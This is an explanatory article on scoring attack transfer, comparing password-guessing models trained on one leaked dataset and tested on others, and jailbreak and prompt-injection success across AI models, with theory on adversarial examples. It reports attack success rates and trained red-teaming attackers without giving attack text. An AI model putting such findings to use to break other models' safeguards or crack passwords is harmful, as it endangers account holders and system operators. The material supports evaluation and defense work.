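# Training attacks on one population and deploying them on another in AI evaluations

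## Source populations, target populations and how transfer is scored

Researchers use *transfer* to mean that an attack developed on one population also works on another. In password guessing, for example, a developer trains a model on leaked passwords from one website, uses it to generate a long list of guesses, and counts how many passwords in a test set the list matches. Guesses learned from the users of an American gaming site match many other passwords from that site, but usually fewer from a professional network or a Russian mail service. People who evaluate AI systems face the same difficulty. They may find an input that defeats one model's safety training and want to know whether it defeats another's, or measure an AI agent's hacking skill on practice exercises and want to know what it could do to a company's network.

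For *MAYA*, a benchmark for password-guessing models, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) tested FLA, a neural network that builds passwords one character at a time. They trained it on passwords from RockYou, a gaming site that lost about 32 million of them in 2009. With 500 million guesses, FLA matched 60.47% of a set of RockYou passwords that it had not seen in training, but only 31.53% of passwords from a 2012 leak at LinkedIn. Most of that drop happened because LinkedIn's passwords are harder to guess, not because the attack moved to a new population. Even after training on LinkedIn's own passwords, FLA matched only 36.37% of them.

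### The terms in three fields

The *source population* is the set of passwords, models, tasks or systems used to develop an attack, and the *target population* is the set the attack is then used on. *Home success* is the success rate when the two are the same. It must be measured on held-out cases, which are not used in development, because a program that merely memorised its training data would otherwise score perfectly. *Transfer success* is the success rate on a different target population. In the RockYou case, home success is 60.47% and transfer success on LinkedIn is 31.53%.

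A percentage score depends on what is counted. Corrias and colleagues hold back a fifth of each dataset for testing and remove duplicates from it, so a password chosen by thousands of people counts the same as one chosen by a single person. Their 60.47% is therefore a share of distinct passwords, and the same guesses could open a quite different share of accounts.

Every success rate also depends on the *attack budget*, which is the guesses, attempts, tokens or money that the evaluator allows. Changing the budget can change which attack transfers better. In *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*, Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020) tested six guessing tools on pairs of leaked datasets, always training on one site and testing on another. They used a budget of one million guesses to represent an attacker trying a live login page, and 300 million to represent one who has stolen the password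 file and can work offline. Their simplest tool tries the source site's own passwords, most common first. At one million guesses, it matched 23.2% of target passwords on average, compared with 17.7% for a neural network. At 300 million, the neural network matched 40.8% and the simple tool 30.5%, partly because the simple tool had run out of passwords to try long before.

For a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to help with something its safety training should make it refuse, the populations are usually models. A researcher finds the input on one model and tries it on others. The budget is the number of tries, and a large budget can hide differences between targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), based on a public contest in attacking AI agents, gives success rates for a curated set of attacks at several budgets. With one query per test behaviour, the attacks made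 models break their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate was near 100% for most models, so an evaluator who looked only at that budget would find little transfer loss.

In cyber evaluations, the populations are tasks or systems: puzzles in which an agent must recover hidden text, programs with known flaws, or a *cyber range*, which is a simulated computer network for testing multi-step attacks. Suppose a team builds and tunes a hacking agent on one family of puzzles. Its home success is the share of unseen puzzles it solves from that family, and its transfer success might be the share of a range it completes. A single attempt can take many steps, so it often makes more sense to set the budget in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or money than in attempts.

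A *transfer matrix* puts all of this in one table, with sources as rows, targets as columns and success rates in the cells. The diagonal cells show home success. Here is the matrix for FLA on three of the leaked datasets in MAYA. The third is from 000webhost, a free web-hosting service breached in 2015.

| FLA trained on | Tested on RockYou | Tested on LinkedIn | Tested on 000webhost |
|---|---|---|---|
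| RockYou | 60.47% | 31.53% | 17.31% |
| LinkedIn | 45.09% | 36.37% | 19.01% |
| 000webhost | 26.72% | 22.81% | 32.28% |

### Three things that go by the name of transfer

The simplest kind is a fixed attack, reused unchanged. Examples are Parish and colleagues' list of common passwords and a stored *prompt injection*, which is text that gets an AI system to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed attacks from a contest, with no further tuning, on models that the contest had not included. The attacks worked 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. FLA is also a fixed attack, since its guesses are set before it is run on the target site. Two other models in MAYA do not quite fit, because they adjust their later guesses based on earlier hits, and so develop part of the attack on the target itself.

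A trained attacker is different because it carries over a skill at finding attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a range of defending models. In an early run, the researchers took the attacks it had found against one of nine defenders and replayed them on the other eight, where they did not always work. Yet the finished attacker found new attacks that worked in scenarios and on systems outside its training. The same system can thus transfer poorly when its existing attacks are replayed and well when it searches for new ones. The skill does not carry over automatically, since attackers trained against an unchanging defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others.

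A trained attacker can usually query its target while it searches, which makes source and target harder to separate. With enough queries, it is developing the attack on the target population, and only its general search strategy comes from the source. A transfer score for such a system means little unless it is reported with the number of queries.

The two populations can also consist of goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model at Nvidia to elicit certain kinds of bad behaviour from other models, then tested it on kinds it had not trained on. It succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals and 29.35% of the time on the new ones, a relative drop of about 65%. However, another AI model judged success on the first set, while rule-based detectors judged it on the second. Before any training,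 the same model scored 33.89% and 20.87% on the two sets, a relative drop of 38% that cannot be a failure to transfer, since it had not yet learned anything on either. Some of the 65% drop after training therefore probably comes from the change of goals and scorer alone. Training also raised the success rate on the new goals by about eight and a half percentage points.

Sometimes an evaluator measures a model's general capability on one benchmark and infers how it would do on another, or on a real network, without transferring any attack. Nobody built the model for the first benchmark in particular, so there is no true source population, and the matrix shrinks to a single row with one score per benchmark. Dividing one of those scores by another shows which benchmark is harder, but gives almost no evidence about whether the inference is safe. Checking the inference requires many models and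 some evidence that those that do well on the first benchmark also do well on the second. *Contamination*, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, unintentionally turns the benchmark into a source population, and the evaluator then mistakes an inflated home score for general capability.

### Source drop and target shortfall

Write S(i,j) for the success rate of an attack that someone developed on population i and used on population j. Two measures of loss follow, and they differ only in what they divide by:

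source drop = 1 − S(i,j) / S(i,i)

target shortfall = 1 − S(i,j) / S(j,j)

*Source drop* compares an attack's score on the target population with its score on the source population. It is useful to someone who has a source score and wants to predict the result on another population. *Target shortfall* compares the attack's score on the target with the score the same method achieves when it is developed directly on the target. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, because it measures how much an attacker loses by not having the target's data.

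When FLA is trained on RockYou and tested on LinkedIn, the source drop is 1 − 31.53/60.47, or about 48%, so the attack does about half as well as it did on RockYou. The target shortfall is 1 − 31.53/36.37, or about 13%, so it does nearly as well as an FLA model trained on LinkedIn.

In the other direction, FLA trained on LinkedIn matches 45.09% of RockYou's passwords and 36.37% of LinkedIn's, so its source drop is minus 24%. By that measure, the attack improved on the new population. But its target shortfall is 25%, because a model trained on RockYou would have matched 60.47%. The source drop doesn't show this loss from having only LinkedIn's data.

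The same arithmetic on the rest of the matrix gives six pairs.

| Source and target | Source drop | Target shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| RockYou to LinkedIn | 48% | 13% |
| LinkedIn to RockYou | −24% | 25% |
| LinkedIn to 000webhost | 48% | 41% |
| RockYou to 000webhost | 71% | 46% |
| 000webhost to LinkedIn | 29% | 37% |
| 000webhost to RockYou | 17% | 56% |

Ranking the pairs by source drop gives little idea of how they rank by target shortfall. RockYou to LinkedIn and LinkedIn to 000webhost have the same source drop, but the target shortfall, which is the attacker's loss from having the wrong data, is three times as large for the second pair. 000webhost to RockYou has the smallest positive source drop in the table and the largest target shortfall.

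The reason is that targets differ in difficulty, and the source drop absorbs that difference. A line of algebra separates the two parts:

1 − source drop = (1 − target shortfall) × S(j,j) / S(i,i)

For transfer from RockYou to LinkedIn, the decomposition is 0.52 = 0.87 × 0.60. The last factor is the ratio of the two sites' home scores. It accounts for most of the loss here, even though it doesn't depend on how well attacks transfer between the sites. In the opposite direction, this factor is 1.66, which is large enough to make a real loss from transfer look like a gain.

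The idea of using both reference points comes from research on ordinary language tasks. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines "source drop" and "target drop" as plain differences in score, whereas the formulas above use shares. With differences, the source drop equals the target drop plus the gap between the two home scores. For RockYou to LinkedIn, the source drop is 28.94 points, made up of a 4.84-point target drop and a 24.10-point gap in difficulty. Shares make it possible to compare a strong method with a weak one, but they become unstable when the home score is low. At a home success of 2%, a one-point change in transfer success moves the source drop, expressed as a share, by 50 percentage points.

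Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, and found that a large source drop often meant only that the new domain was harder. Among models that learned a task from a few examples in the prompt, the gap in home scores accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in source drop and 25% to 55% of the variation in target drop, depending on the task. The algebra also applies to jailbreaks and hacking, but the percentages may not, because none of these tasks involved an attack.

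They also sort shifts by the signs of the two drops. RockYou to LinkedIn is a "Classic" shift, in which the attack does worse than it did on its source site and worse than a model trained on the target. LinkedIn to RockYou is "Unobserved" because the attack does worse only than the model trained on the target, so someone without the target's data would never notice the loss. In an "Observed" shift, the attack does worse than on its source site but better than the model trained on the target. In a "No Challenge" shift, it does better than both. FLA produces neither of the last two kinds on these three sites, but PassFlow, a weaker model in MAYA, produces a "No Challenge" shift when it trains on passwords from the Chinese shopping site Taobao and guesses RockYou's.

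Both formulas need cells that many studies leave empty. Parish and colleagues ran 180 combinations of tool, source and target, always with the source and target on different sites. Their results show which sources and tools do best on average, but readers can't calculate either loss without the same-site results on the diagonal. A single summary figure can also be ambiguous. Corrias and colleagues give FLA a "cross-community loss" of 30%, which they describe as a weighted average relative to the setting where training and test data match. That description fits either formula, and the six pairs behind the figure give losses from −24% to 71% under one formula and from 13% to 56% under the other.

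### What the cells must have in common

Dividing one success rate by another makes sense only if both measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger are based on rates that measure different things.

An easy mistake in scoring transfer is to compare success rates computed over different sets of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 8.5% of all attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. In a later replay of 2,679 attacks that had each already worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second rate is higher because of this selection, not because the model had become weaker. The first rate includes every contestant's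 failed attempts. Dividing the second rate by the first would therefore wrongly suggest that transfer made the attacks about five times as effective.

Selection also distorts the diagonal. An attack that worked once can fail when it is run again on the same model, because a language model can respond differently to the same input each time, so a set of proven attacks can have a home success rate below 100%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their attacks on the models they came from, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, half or more worked a second time. If an attack set succeeds on 40% of tries against a new model, the source drop is 60% relative to an assumed home score of 100%, but only 20% relative to a measured home score of 50%.

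Scores from repeated sampling can be combined in different ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten responses to each input from each of 20 models and had an AI judge score every response from 0 to 1. They call the mean of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. An input that draws one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Angell and colleagues use strength on one model to predict success on another, which is reasonable for prediction, but a source drop with one measure in the numerator and the other in the denominator would be meaningless.

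Their study also uses the word "source" loosely. The 10,329 inputs came from an existing collection and had not been built on any of the 20 models, so the source model is only the one the researchers looked at first. They define a jailbreak as transferable if success on the source implies success on the target. This definition applies to individual inputs, whereas S(i,j) is a rate over a whole population of cases. In contests, the source can be unclear for another reason. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so an attack recorded under one model may derive largely from attempts on several others.

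## What theory says about attacks moving to a new population

Source drop and target shortfall describe a loss already measured. With a good enough theory, an evaluator could predict the loss, or at least bound it, from facts about the two populations. Such predictions work best for the simplest attack, a fixed list of password guesses.

### A fixed list of guesses

Suppose a site's users choose passwords according to a distribution P, in which password i has probability pᵢ. An attacker tries a list L of guesses on a random account and gets in if the user's password is on the list. The success rate is the sum of pᵢ over the list, called the list's *probability mass*, P(L). On another site, with distribution Q, the same list has success rate Q(L). Malone and Maher (2011), in *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices*, used such sums to compare four leaks, guessing each site's passwords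 in order of their popularity on another site.

The *total variation distance* between the two sites is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The list's success rates on the two sites, P(L) and Q(L), can differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all passwords. P(L) − Q(L) is the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over the list, so it is largest when L contains exactly the passwords that are more common on the first site. It then equals the sum of all the positive differences. Since both distributions sum to 1, the positive and negative differences are equal in total size, so each total is half the sum of absolute differences. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound for Q(L) − P(L).

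Here is an example with only four possible passwords.

| Password | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
| Third | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth | 10% | 30% |

The distance is half of 10 + 10 + 0 + 20, or 20 percentage points. A list of the first two passwords succeeds 70% of the time on site A and 50% on site B, and this 20-point drop is the largest the bound allows. The success rate for a list of the first and third passwords drops by only 10 points.

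The source drop is at most the distance divided by home success, here 20/70, or 29%. At site B, site A's best list can fall short of the best list of the same length by at most twice the distance, because the success rate of each list can change by at most the distance when the list changes sites. In the example, the best pair for site B succeeds 60% of the time, so site A's list falls 10 points short, within the limit of 40.

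The target shortfall measures an attack against what the same method achieves with the target's data. The best possible list is a harder standard, and the gap between the two can be large. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (Blocki and Liu, 2021) found that, with about 8.4 million guesses, an attacker who knew the true distribution of 000webhost passwords would crack at least 39% of them, while none of the guessing models it analysed would crack more than 14%.

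*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Mismatched Guesswork* (Mariona, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar bound for the number of guesses. The attacker keeps guessing until successful, using the best order for the wrong distribution. With n possible passwords and a total variation distance of at most ε between the two distributions, the wrong order adds at most 2(n − 1)ε guesses on average. For 14.3 million passwords, the number of distinct ones in Malone and Maher's copy of RockYou, a distance of 1% allows about 287,000 extra guesses. Above a distance of one half, the bound is useless, because the wrong order can never add more than n − 1 guesses on average.

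Total variation distance is a poor guide to how well attacks on real passwords transfer, because so many passwords are unique. If 30% of users on each of two sites choose from the same hundred common passwords, in the same proportions, and everyone else picks something that nobody on the other site uses, the distance is 70 percentage points. Yet a list of the hundred common passwords succeeds 30% of the time on both sites. The distance is the largest difference in success rate that any list could have between the sites, and here the list with that difference would consist of thousands of personal passwords that no attacker could write down in advance.

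Unique passwords also make the distance hard to estimate. In a leak of 7,300 Hotmail passwords, 6,250 occur only once, according to *Exploring the Impact of Password Dataset Distribution on Guessing* (2018). A standard estimate of the chance that another user's password is missing from a sample is the share of the sample that occurs only once, which here is 86%. Two samples of this size from the same site would therefore appear at least about 86 points apart, even though the true distance is zero.

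Estimating how well one particular list will do is much easier. If the attacker fixed the list beforehand, 10,000 passwords drawn at random from the target are enough to estimate its success rate to within two percentage points with over 99.9% confidence, by an inequality that Blocki and Liu also use. But this requires a small test on the target population, and evaluators usually turn to theory because they can't run one.

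### The domain adaptation bound

The best-known general result about moving to a new population concerns classifiers, which are programs that answer a question about an input, such as whether an email is spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right answers. For any yes-or-no classifier h from some class H, they prove that

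target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong on the source domain. The *divergence*, d, measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. ½d is never larger than the total variation distance, because it ignores differences that these classifiers can't detect. The last term, λ, is the combined error on the two domains of the best joint predictor, the single classifier in H that makes this error lowest.

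The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on the target only where the best joint predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the target than on the source, and they can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, ½d is 10% and λ is 8%, the target error is at most 23%.

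An evaluator can measure the source error directly and can estimate the divergence from samples of both populations without knowing any right answers, essentially by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does little better than chance, the divergence is small. But λ depends on the right answers for the target. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the normal case, which is reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree on what it is.

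λ may account for the whole difficulty of transferring attacks. Suppose an evaluator trains a classifier to predict which inputs will jailbreak one model and uses it on the same inputs for a second model. The inputs haven't changed, so the divergence is zero. But if the two models respond differently to 30% of the inputs, any single predictor must be wrong about one of the models on each of those inputs, so λ is at least 30%. The evaluator can find out how often the models differ only by running inputs on the second model.

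The theorem fits predictions about attacks better than it fits attacks themselves. The last step of the proof assumes there is one right answer, so two correct classifiers must agree. That step fails for attacks, because completely different inputs can jailbreak the same model. Ben-David and colleagues also assume that cases come independently from fixed distributions, but real attackers look for weak targets, and defenders change their systems after an attack.

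### Which differences between populations matter

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was measured. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that researchers usually list threats to external validity but rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere. They call a result *transportable* if such assumptions and the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new population without repeating the experiment there.

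The main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, its overall effect in New York is the average of the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by each group's share of New York's population.

The same calculation could apply to a cyber evaluation. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of unpatched machines and 10% of patched ones in a test network where half the machines are patched, so its overall success rate is 35%. In a company where 90% of machines are patched, the predicted rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10%, or 15%. This prediction is right only if patching protects the company's machines as well as it protected the test machines and nothing else that affects the attack differs between the two networks.

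Reweighting can also go wrong when the recorded variable is only a proxy for the one that influences the treatment's effect. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't influence the treatment's effect, but they are related to age. If New Yorkers' scores differ because they learn languages earlier, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by collecting more of the same data and have to know which process differs between the cities.

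Pearl and Bareinboim state such knowledge explicitly in a *selection diagram*, which shows which variables affect which others and marks each variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that the same process determines it in both. If every variable is marked, the experiment provides no information about the target population.

Some relevant differences between populations appear only after an attack has begun, such as whether defenders notice it. In a medical trial, the counterpart is a change in the body that the treatment causes and that in turn affects the disease. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a result can sometimes still carry over in this case, but researchers need to know how often that change follows treatment in the new population. For a company's network, they need to know how often its defenders notice this sort of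 attack, which they can't learn from an inventory of its machines.

### Why separately trained models can share weaknesses

The theory of transfer between models mostly comes from work on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong but a person would not. These often fool models other than the one they were made for.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain this with the models' *gradients*. A model's loss is a measure of how wrong its answer is, and the gradient is the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest. An attacker who knows the target model follows its gradient. One who has only a source model follows that model's gradient instead. For small changes of a fixed size, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, the ratio between the two increases in the target's loss is

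increase from the transferred attack / increase from the direct attack = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At 60 degrees, the transferred attack raises the loss half as much as an attack made for the target. One minus the cosine is thus a kind of target shortfall, though in loss instead of success rate. The two can diverge, because half the increase may still be enough to change the model's answer, or may fall just short.

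Demontis and colleagues identify two other influences on transfer. A target with a larger gradient is more vulnerable to any attack, including a transferred one. And if retraining the source model on other data from the same population changes its loss a lot, an attack may depend on chance features of one training run. Their experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported the analysis, but it does not carry over directly to jailbreaks because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

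Models' gradients can be similar because the models learned the same task. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then shifted each image slightly along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This attack uses no model, but it cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, still scored 76%. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, every sufficiently accurate model of certain simple types is vulnerable to such a shift. In those cases the weakness comes from the task, so training another model separately doesn't remove it.

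They also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries, the points at which an altered image gets a different answer. For two neural networks trained on digits, the boundaries were on average 0.32 units apart in the direction of the attack. The attacks were 5 units in size, much more than needed to cross both boundaries.

Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable to attack without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering a dataset of images of 3s and 7s. They gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the pixels together and identify the digit perfectly. Before the change, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but the attack that fooled one did not fool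 the other.

Even models with the same design can differ in which attacks work on them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small artificial networks that have to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and attacks can exploit the overlaps. When the training data strongly constrained how the concepts were arranged, networks with different random starting points arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. With weaker constraints the rate was 33%, and with uncorrelated data it was 5%. They also found signs of the same mechanism in image classifiers, but they don't argue that it explains all adversarial examples.

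Transfer also depends on where an attack enters the model. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) considered two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently internally. Any attack on the input works equally well on both, but an attack that alters the internal representation usually doesn't transfer. If one network's representation is a random rotation of the other's, the transferred effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it, and its average size shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, to about 1% of the original effect at 4,096 dimensions.

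Defensive training can also create shared weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found in experiments that attacks transferred better among classifiers hardened by training on adversarial examples than among ordinary classifiers or between the two groups, even when the hardened classifiers had different architectures.

### The missing distance

Theory alone can't determine the distance between an evaluation and its intended target. Total variation, divergence, λ and the angle between gradients all have to be measured with data from the target. Researchers have compared leaked password sets, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares language models by which prompts each represents as similar. But for a company's network, there may be no sample of comparable networks to measure, and an evaluator with enough access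 to estimate λ could often just run the attack.

The distance between two populations may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tests two attack methods on programs that detect faked images. With one method, transfer depended more on whether the source and target detectors shared an underlying architecture. With the other, it depended more on whether they shared pretraining and training data.

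## Password guessing experiments across leaked datasets

Breaches have made millions of passwords public, so a researcher can run an attack trained on one population against another instead of estimating the distance between them. Most experiments on leaked passwords simulate a *trawling attack*, in which the attacker tries to guess as many passwords as possible, no matter whose they are. A *targeted attack* uses facts about one person, such as a birthday or an old password. A trawling attacker knows only how other people choose passwords, so success depends on how much those people resemble the target site's users.

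### Programs that guess passwords

The oldest tools, such as John the Ripper and Hashcat, apply rules to a list of words or known passwords to produce variations. Statistical methods learn from leaked passwords instead. A *Markov model* estimates which character is likely to come next, given the previous few, and a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, or PCFG, learns common password templates and the strings that usually fill them.

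Most of the newer programs are neural networks. PassGPT and FLA build passwords one character at a time, using all the preceding characters to choose the next. PassGAN and its successor PLR-GAN are made by training two networks against each other, one to produce passwords and one to tell them from real ones. PassFlow and VGPT2 learn to turn passwords into points in an abstract space and back, so new points yield new passwords. Some of these programs also have a defensive purpose. For example, Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, designed FLA to measure password strength.

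*PassGAN* (2017) proposed letting a network learn the structure of passwords without hand-written rules or prior assumptions. Its test of a network trained on RockYou against LinkedIn passwords is now mainly of historical interest. The test covers only one pair of leaks, and Corrias and colleagues complain that later research often used only the same two. They rebuilt PassGAN for their benchmark, MAYA, and tested it on other pairs as well. Their version trained on RockYou matched 4.72% of LinkedIn's passwords, compared with 3.99% for a version trained on LinkedIn and 31.53% for another model, FLA, trained on RockYou.

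### The MAYA benchmark

Before MAYA, researchers tested their models on different data, with different length limits and numbers of guesses. Corrias and colleagues rebuilt the six neural models named above and ran them on eight leaked datasets, which took more than 15,000 computing hours. The smallest dataset has about 376,000 passwords, from the dating site Ashley Madison, and the largest has about 61 million, from LinkedIn. The others come from RockYou, 000webhost, Taobao, Gmail, the Russian mail service Mail.ru and the Italian mail service Libero.

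From every dataset, the researchers discard passwords that exceed the length limit or contain anything other than unaccented Latin letters, digits and common symbols. They set aside a fifth of the rest as a test set without duplicates, then delete every test password from the training set so that a model gets no credit for memorising. This removes even a password as common as "123456" from the training data if it appears in the test set.

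MAYA removes from the training data any password that also appears in the test set, so the test set stays fixed. Earlier studies usually removed these passwords from the test set instead. Changing the training data therefore changed the test set too, which made it hard to compare models trained on different data.

Corrias and colleagues tested budgets from one million to 500 million guesses and length limits of 8, 10 and 12 characters. All their transfer results use 500 million guesses and the 12-character limit. Parish and colleagues found that the ranking of guessing tools can change with the budget, so the losses below may not hold for an attacker with only a million guesses.

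These figures come from the 2025 preprint. According to its abstract, FLA and PassGPT, the models that build passwords in sequence, were consistently better than traditional tools. Corrias and colleagues were more cautious in the abstract of the final version, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They ranked such models above only other deep-learning methods and called two older statistical approaches "surprisingly highly competitive in many scenarios".

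### Between sites that share a language

The cross-community tests use RockYou, LinkedIn and 000webhost, which Corrias and colleagues treat as three English-language communities. FLA's full matrix and the calculation of its losses between RockYou and LinkedIn appeared earlier. Here are the results of all six models on LinkedIn's passwords.

| Model | Trained on LinkedIn | Trained on RockYou | Trained on 000webhost |
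|---|---|---|---|
| PassGAN | 3.99% | 4.72% | 2.27% |
| VGPT2 | 6.56% | 6.93% | 1.87% |
| PassFlow | 7.10% | 8.16% | 6.58% |
| PLR-GAN | 8.44% | 8.77% | 3.70% |
| PassGPT | 28.58% | 22.08% | 10.41% |
| FLA | 36.37% | 31.53% | 22.81% |

000webhost is the worst training source for every model in the table. When trained on it, PassGPT does 64% worse on LinkedIn's passwords than when trained on LinkedIn's own data, and 72% worse on RockYou's than when trained on RockYou's. This is more likely due to the kind of passwords in the 000webhost leak than to a shortage of data, since the leak contains about 15 million passwords. About 93% of them combine letters and digits, apparently because the site required it, so a model trained on them has seen almost no passwords made of letters alone, which make up 44% of RockYou's.

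Corrias and colleagues write that all the models perform poorly when trained on 000webhost, but PassFlow is a partial exception. It matches 11.44% of RockYou's passwords after training on 000webhost and only 6.61% after training on LinkedIn, so even a source as unusual as 000webhost is not the worst choice for every model and target.

The losses also depend on the amount of training data, and more data can make an attack less successful. FLA matched 41.05% of LinkedIn's passwords after training on 10 million of them, but only 36.37% after training on all of the roughly 40 million available. Corrias and colleagues call this anomalous and don't explain it. The target shortfall from RockYou to LinkedIn is 13% when compared with FLA's full training run and 23% when compared with the better run on less data. An attacker who had LinkedIn's data would presumably use whichever run worked best, so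 23% is arguably the fairer figure.

### Between languages and cultures

For the cross-culture tests, Corrias and colleagues used RockYou again, along with Mail.ru and Taobao. The table's first three rows show home success, and the other six show transfer success.

| Source and target | FLA | PassGPT | PassFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou to RockYou | 60.47% | 48.85% | 18.46% |
| Mail.ru to Mail.ru | 54.95% | 40.35% | 23.24% |
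| Taobao to Taobao | 45.53% | 30.80% | 18.49% |
| RockYou to Mail.ru | 30.10% | 22.30% | 14.86% |
| RockYou to Taobao | 18.71% | 13.65% | 9.83% |
| Mail.ru to RockYou | 26.98% | 15.82% | 16.35% |
| Mail.ru to Taobao | 16.36% | 10.74% | 13.25% |
| Taobao to RockYou | 23.77% | 13.26% | 19.55% |
| Taobao to Mail.ru | 20.94% | 13.61% | 20.20% |

Depending on the source and target, FLA matches 45% to 64% fewer passwords than it would if trained on the target's own data. The sources differ in both culture and size, but size explains little of the loss. Mail.ru's training set has about 2 million passwords and RockYou's has about 10 million. FLA trained on only 2 million RockYou passwords matched 57.36% of RockYou's test set. Using that result as the baseline reduces the loss from Mail.ru to RockYou only from 55% to 53%. For PassGPT, the same adjustment reduces it from 68% to 62%.

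Corrias and colleagues report average losses across these tests of 58.53% for FLA, 66.15% for PassGPT and 14.58% for PassFlow. Their description of the measure is ambiguous, but the matrices are consistent with target shortfall weighted by test set size. RockYou has the largest test set of the three and seems to carry about 60% of the weight. This lowers PassFlow's average loss, because its losses on RockYou's passwords are small and in one case negative. Without the weighting, PassFlow's average loss is about 22%, still far below FLA's 58% and PassGPT's 62%. LinkedIn carries about 70% of the weight in the cross-community average, so that figure mostly describes how well models trained elsewhere guess LinkedIn's passwords.

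FLA is nevertheless the stronger attack. Across cultures it matches 23.27% of passwords on average, compared with PassFlow's 16.17%, and it does better on each of the six pairs. PassFlow's score drops less across cultures because it starts from much lower home scores. A site owner who wanted to know how many passwords were at risk would learn more from FLA's 23.27% than from the drop in either model's score.

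However, second place changes between same-dataset and cross-culture tests. PassGPT matches more than twice as many of RockYou's passwords as PassFlow when both train on RockYou, but PassFlow does better on four of the six cross-culture pairs. When trained on Taobao and tested on Mail.ru, PassFlow does nearly as well as FLA. A researcher who dropped PassFlow after training and testing both models on RockYou would underestimate the danger from an attacker with only Chinese or Russian data.

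### Do weaker models transfer better?

PassGAN, VGPT2, PassFlow and PLR-GAN all guess LinkedIn's passwords slightly better after training on RockYou than after training on LinkedIn. FLA and PassGPT do worse after training on RockYou. Corrias and colleagues suggest that the weaker models can't capture the finer details of their training data, so they learn broad patterns that hold on other sites too.

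Their own averages don't support this well, though it is plausible. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest by home success across all eight datasets.

| Model | Home success | Cross-community loss | Cross-culture loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassGAN | 8.85% | 24.16% | 48.67% |
| VGPT2 | 11.79% | 32.49% | 57.11% |
| PassFlow | 12.76% | 6.84% | 14.58% |
| PLR-GAN | 14.88% | 32.42% | 49.27% |
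| PassGPT | 37.21% | 42.15% | 66.15% |
| FLA | 49.21% | 30.13% | 58.53% |

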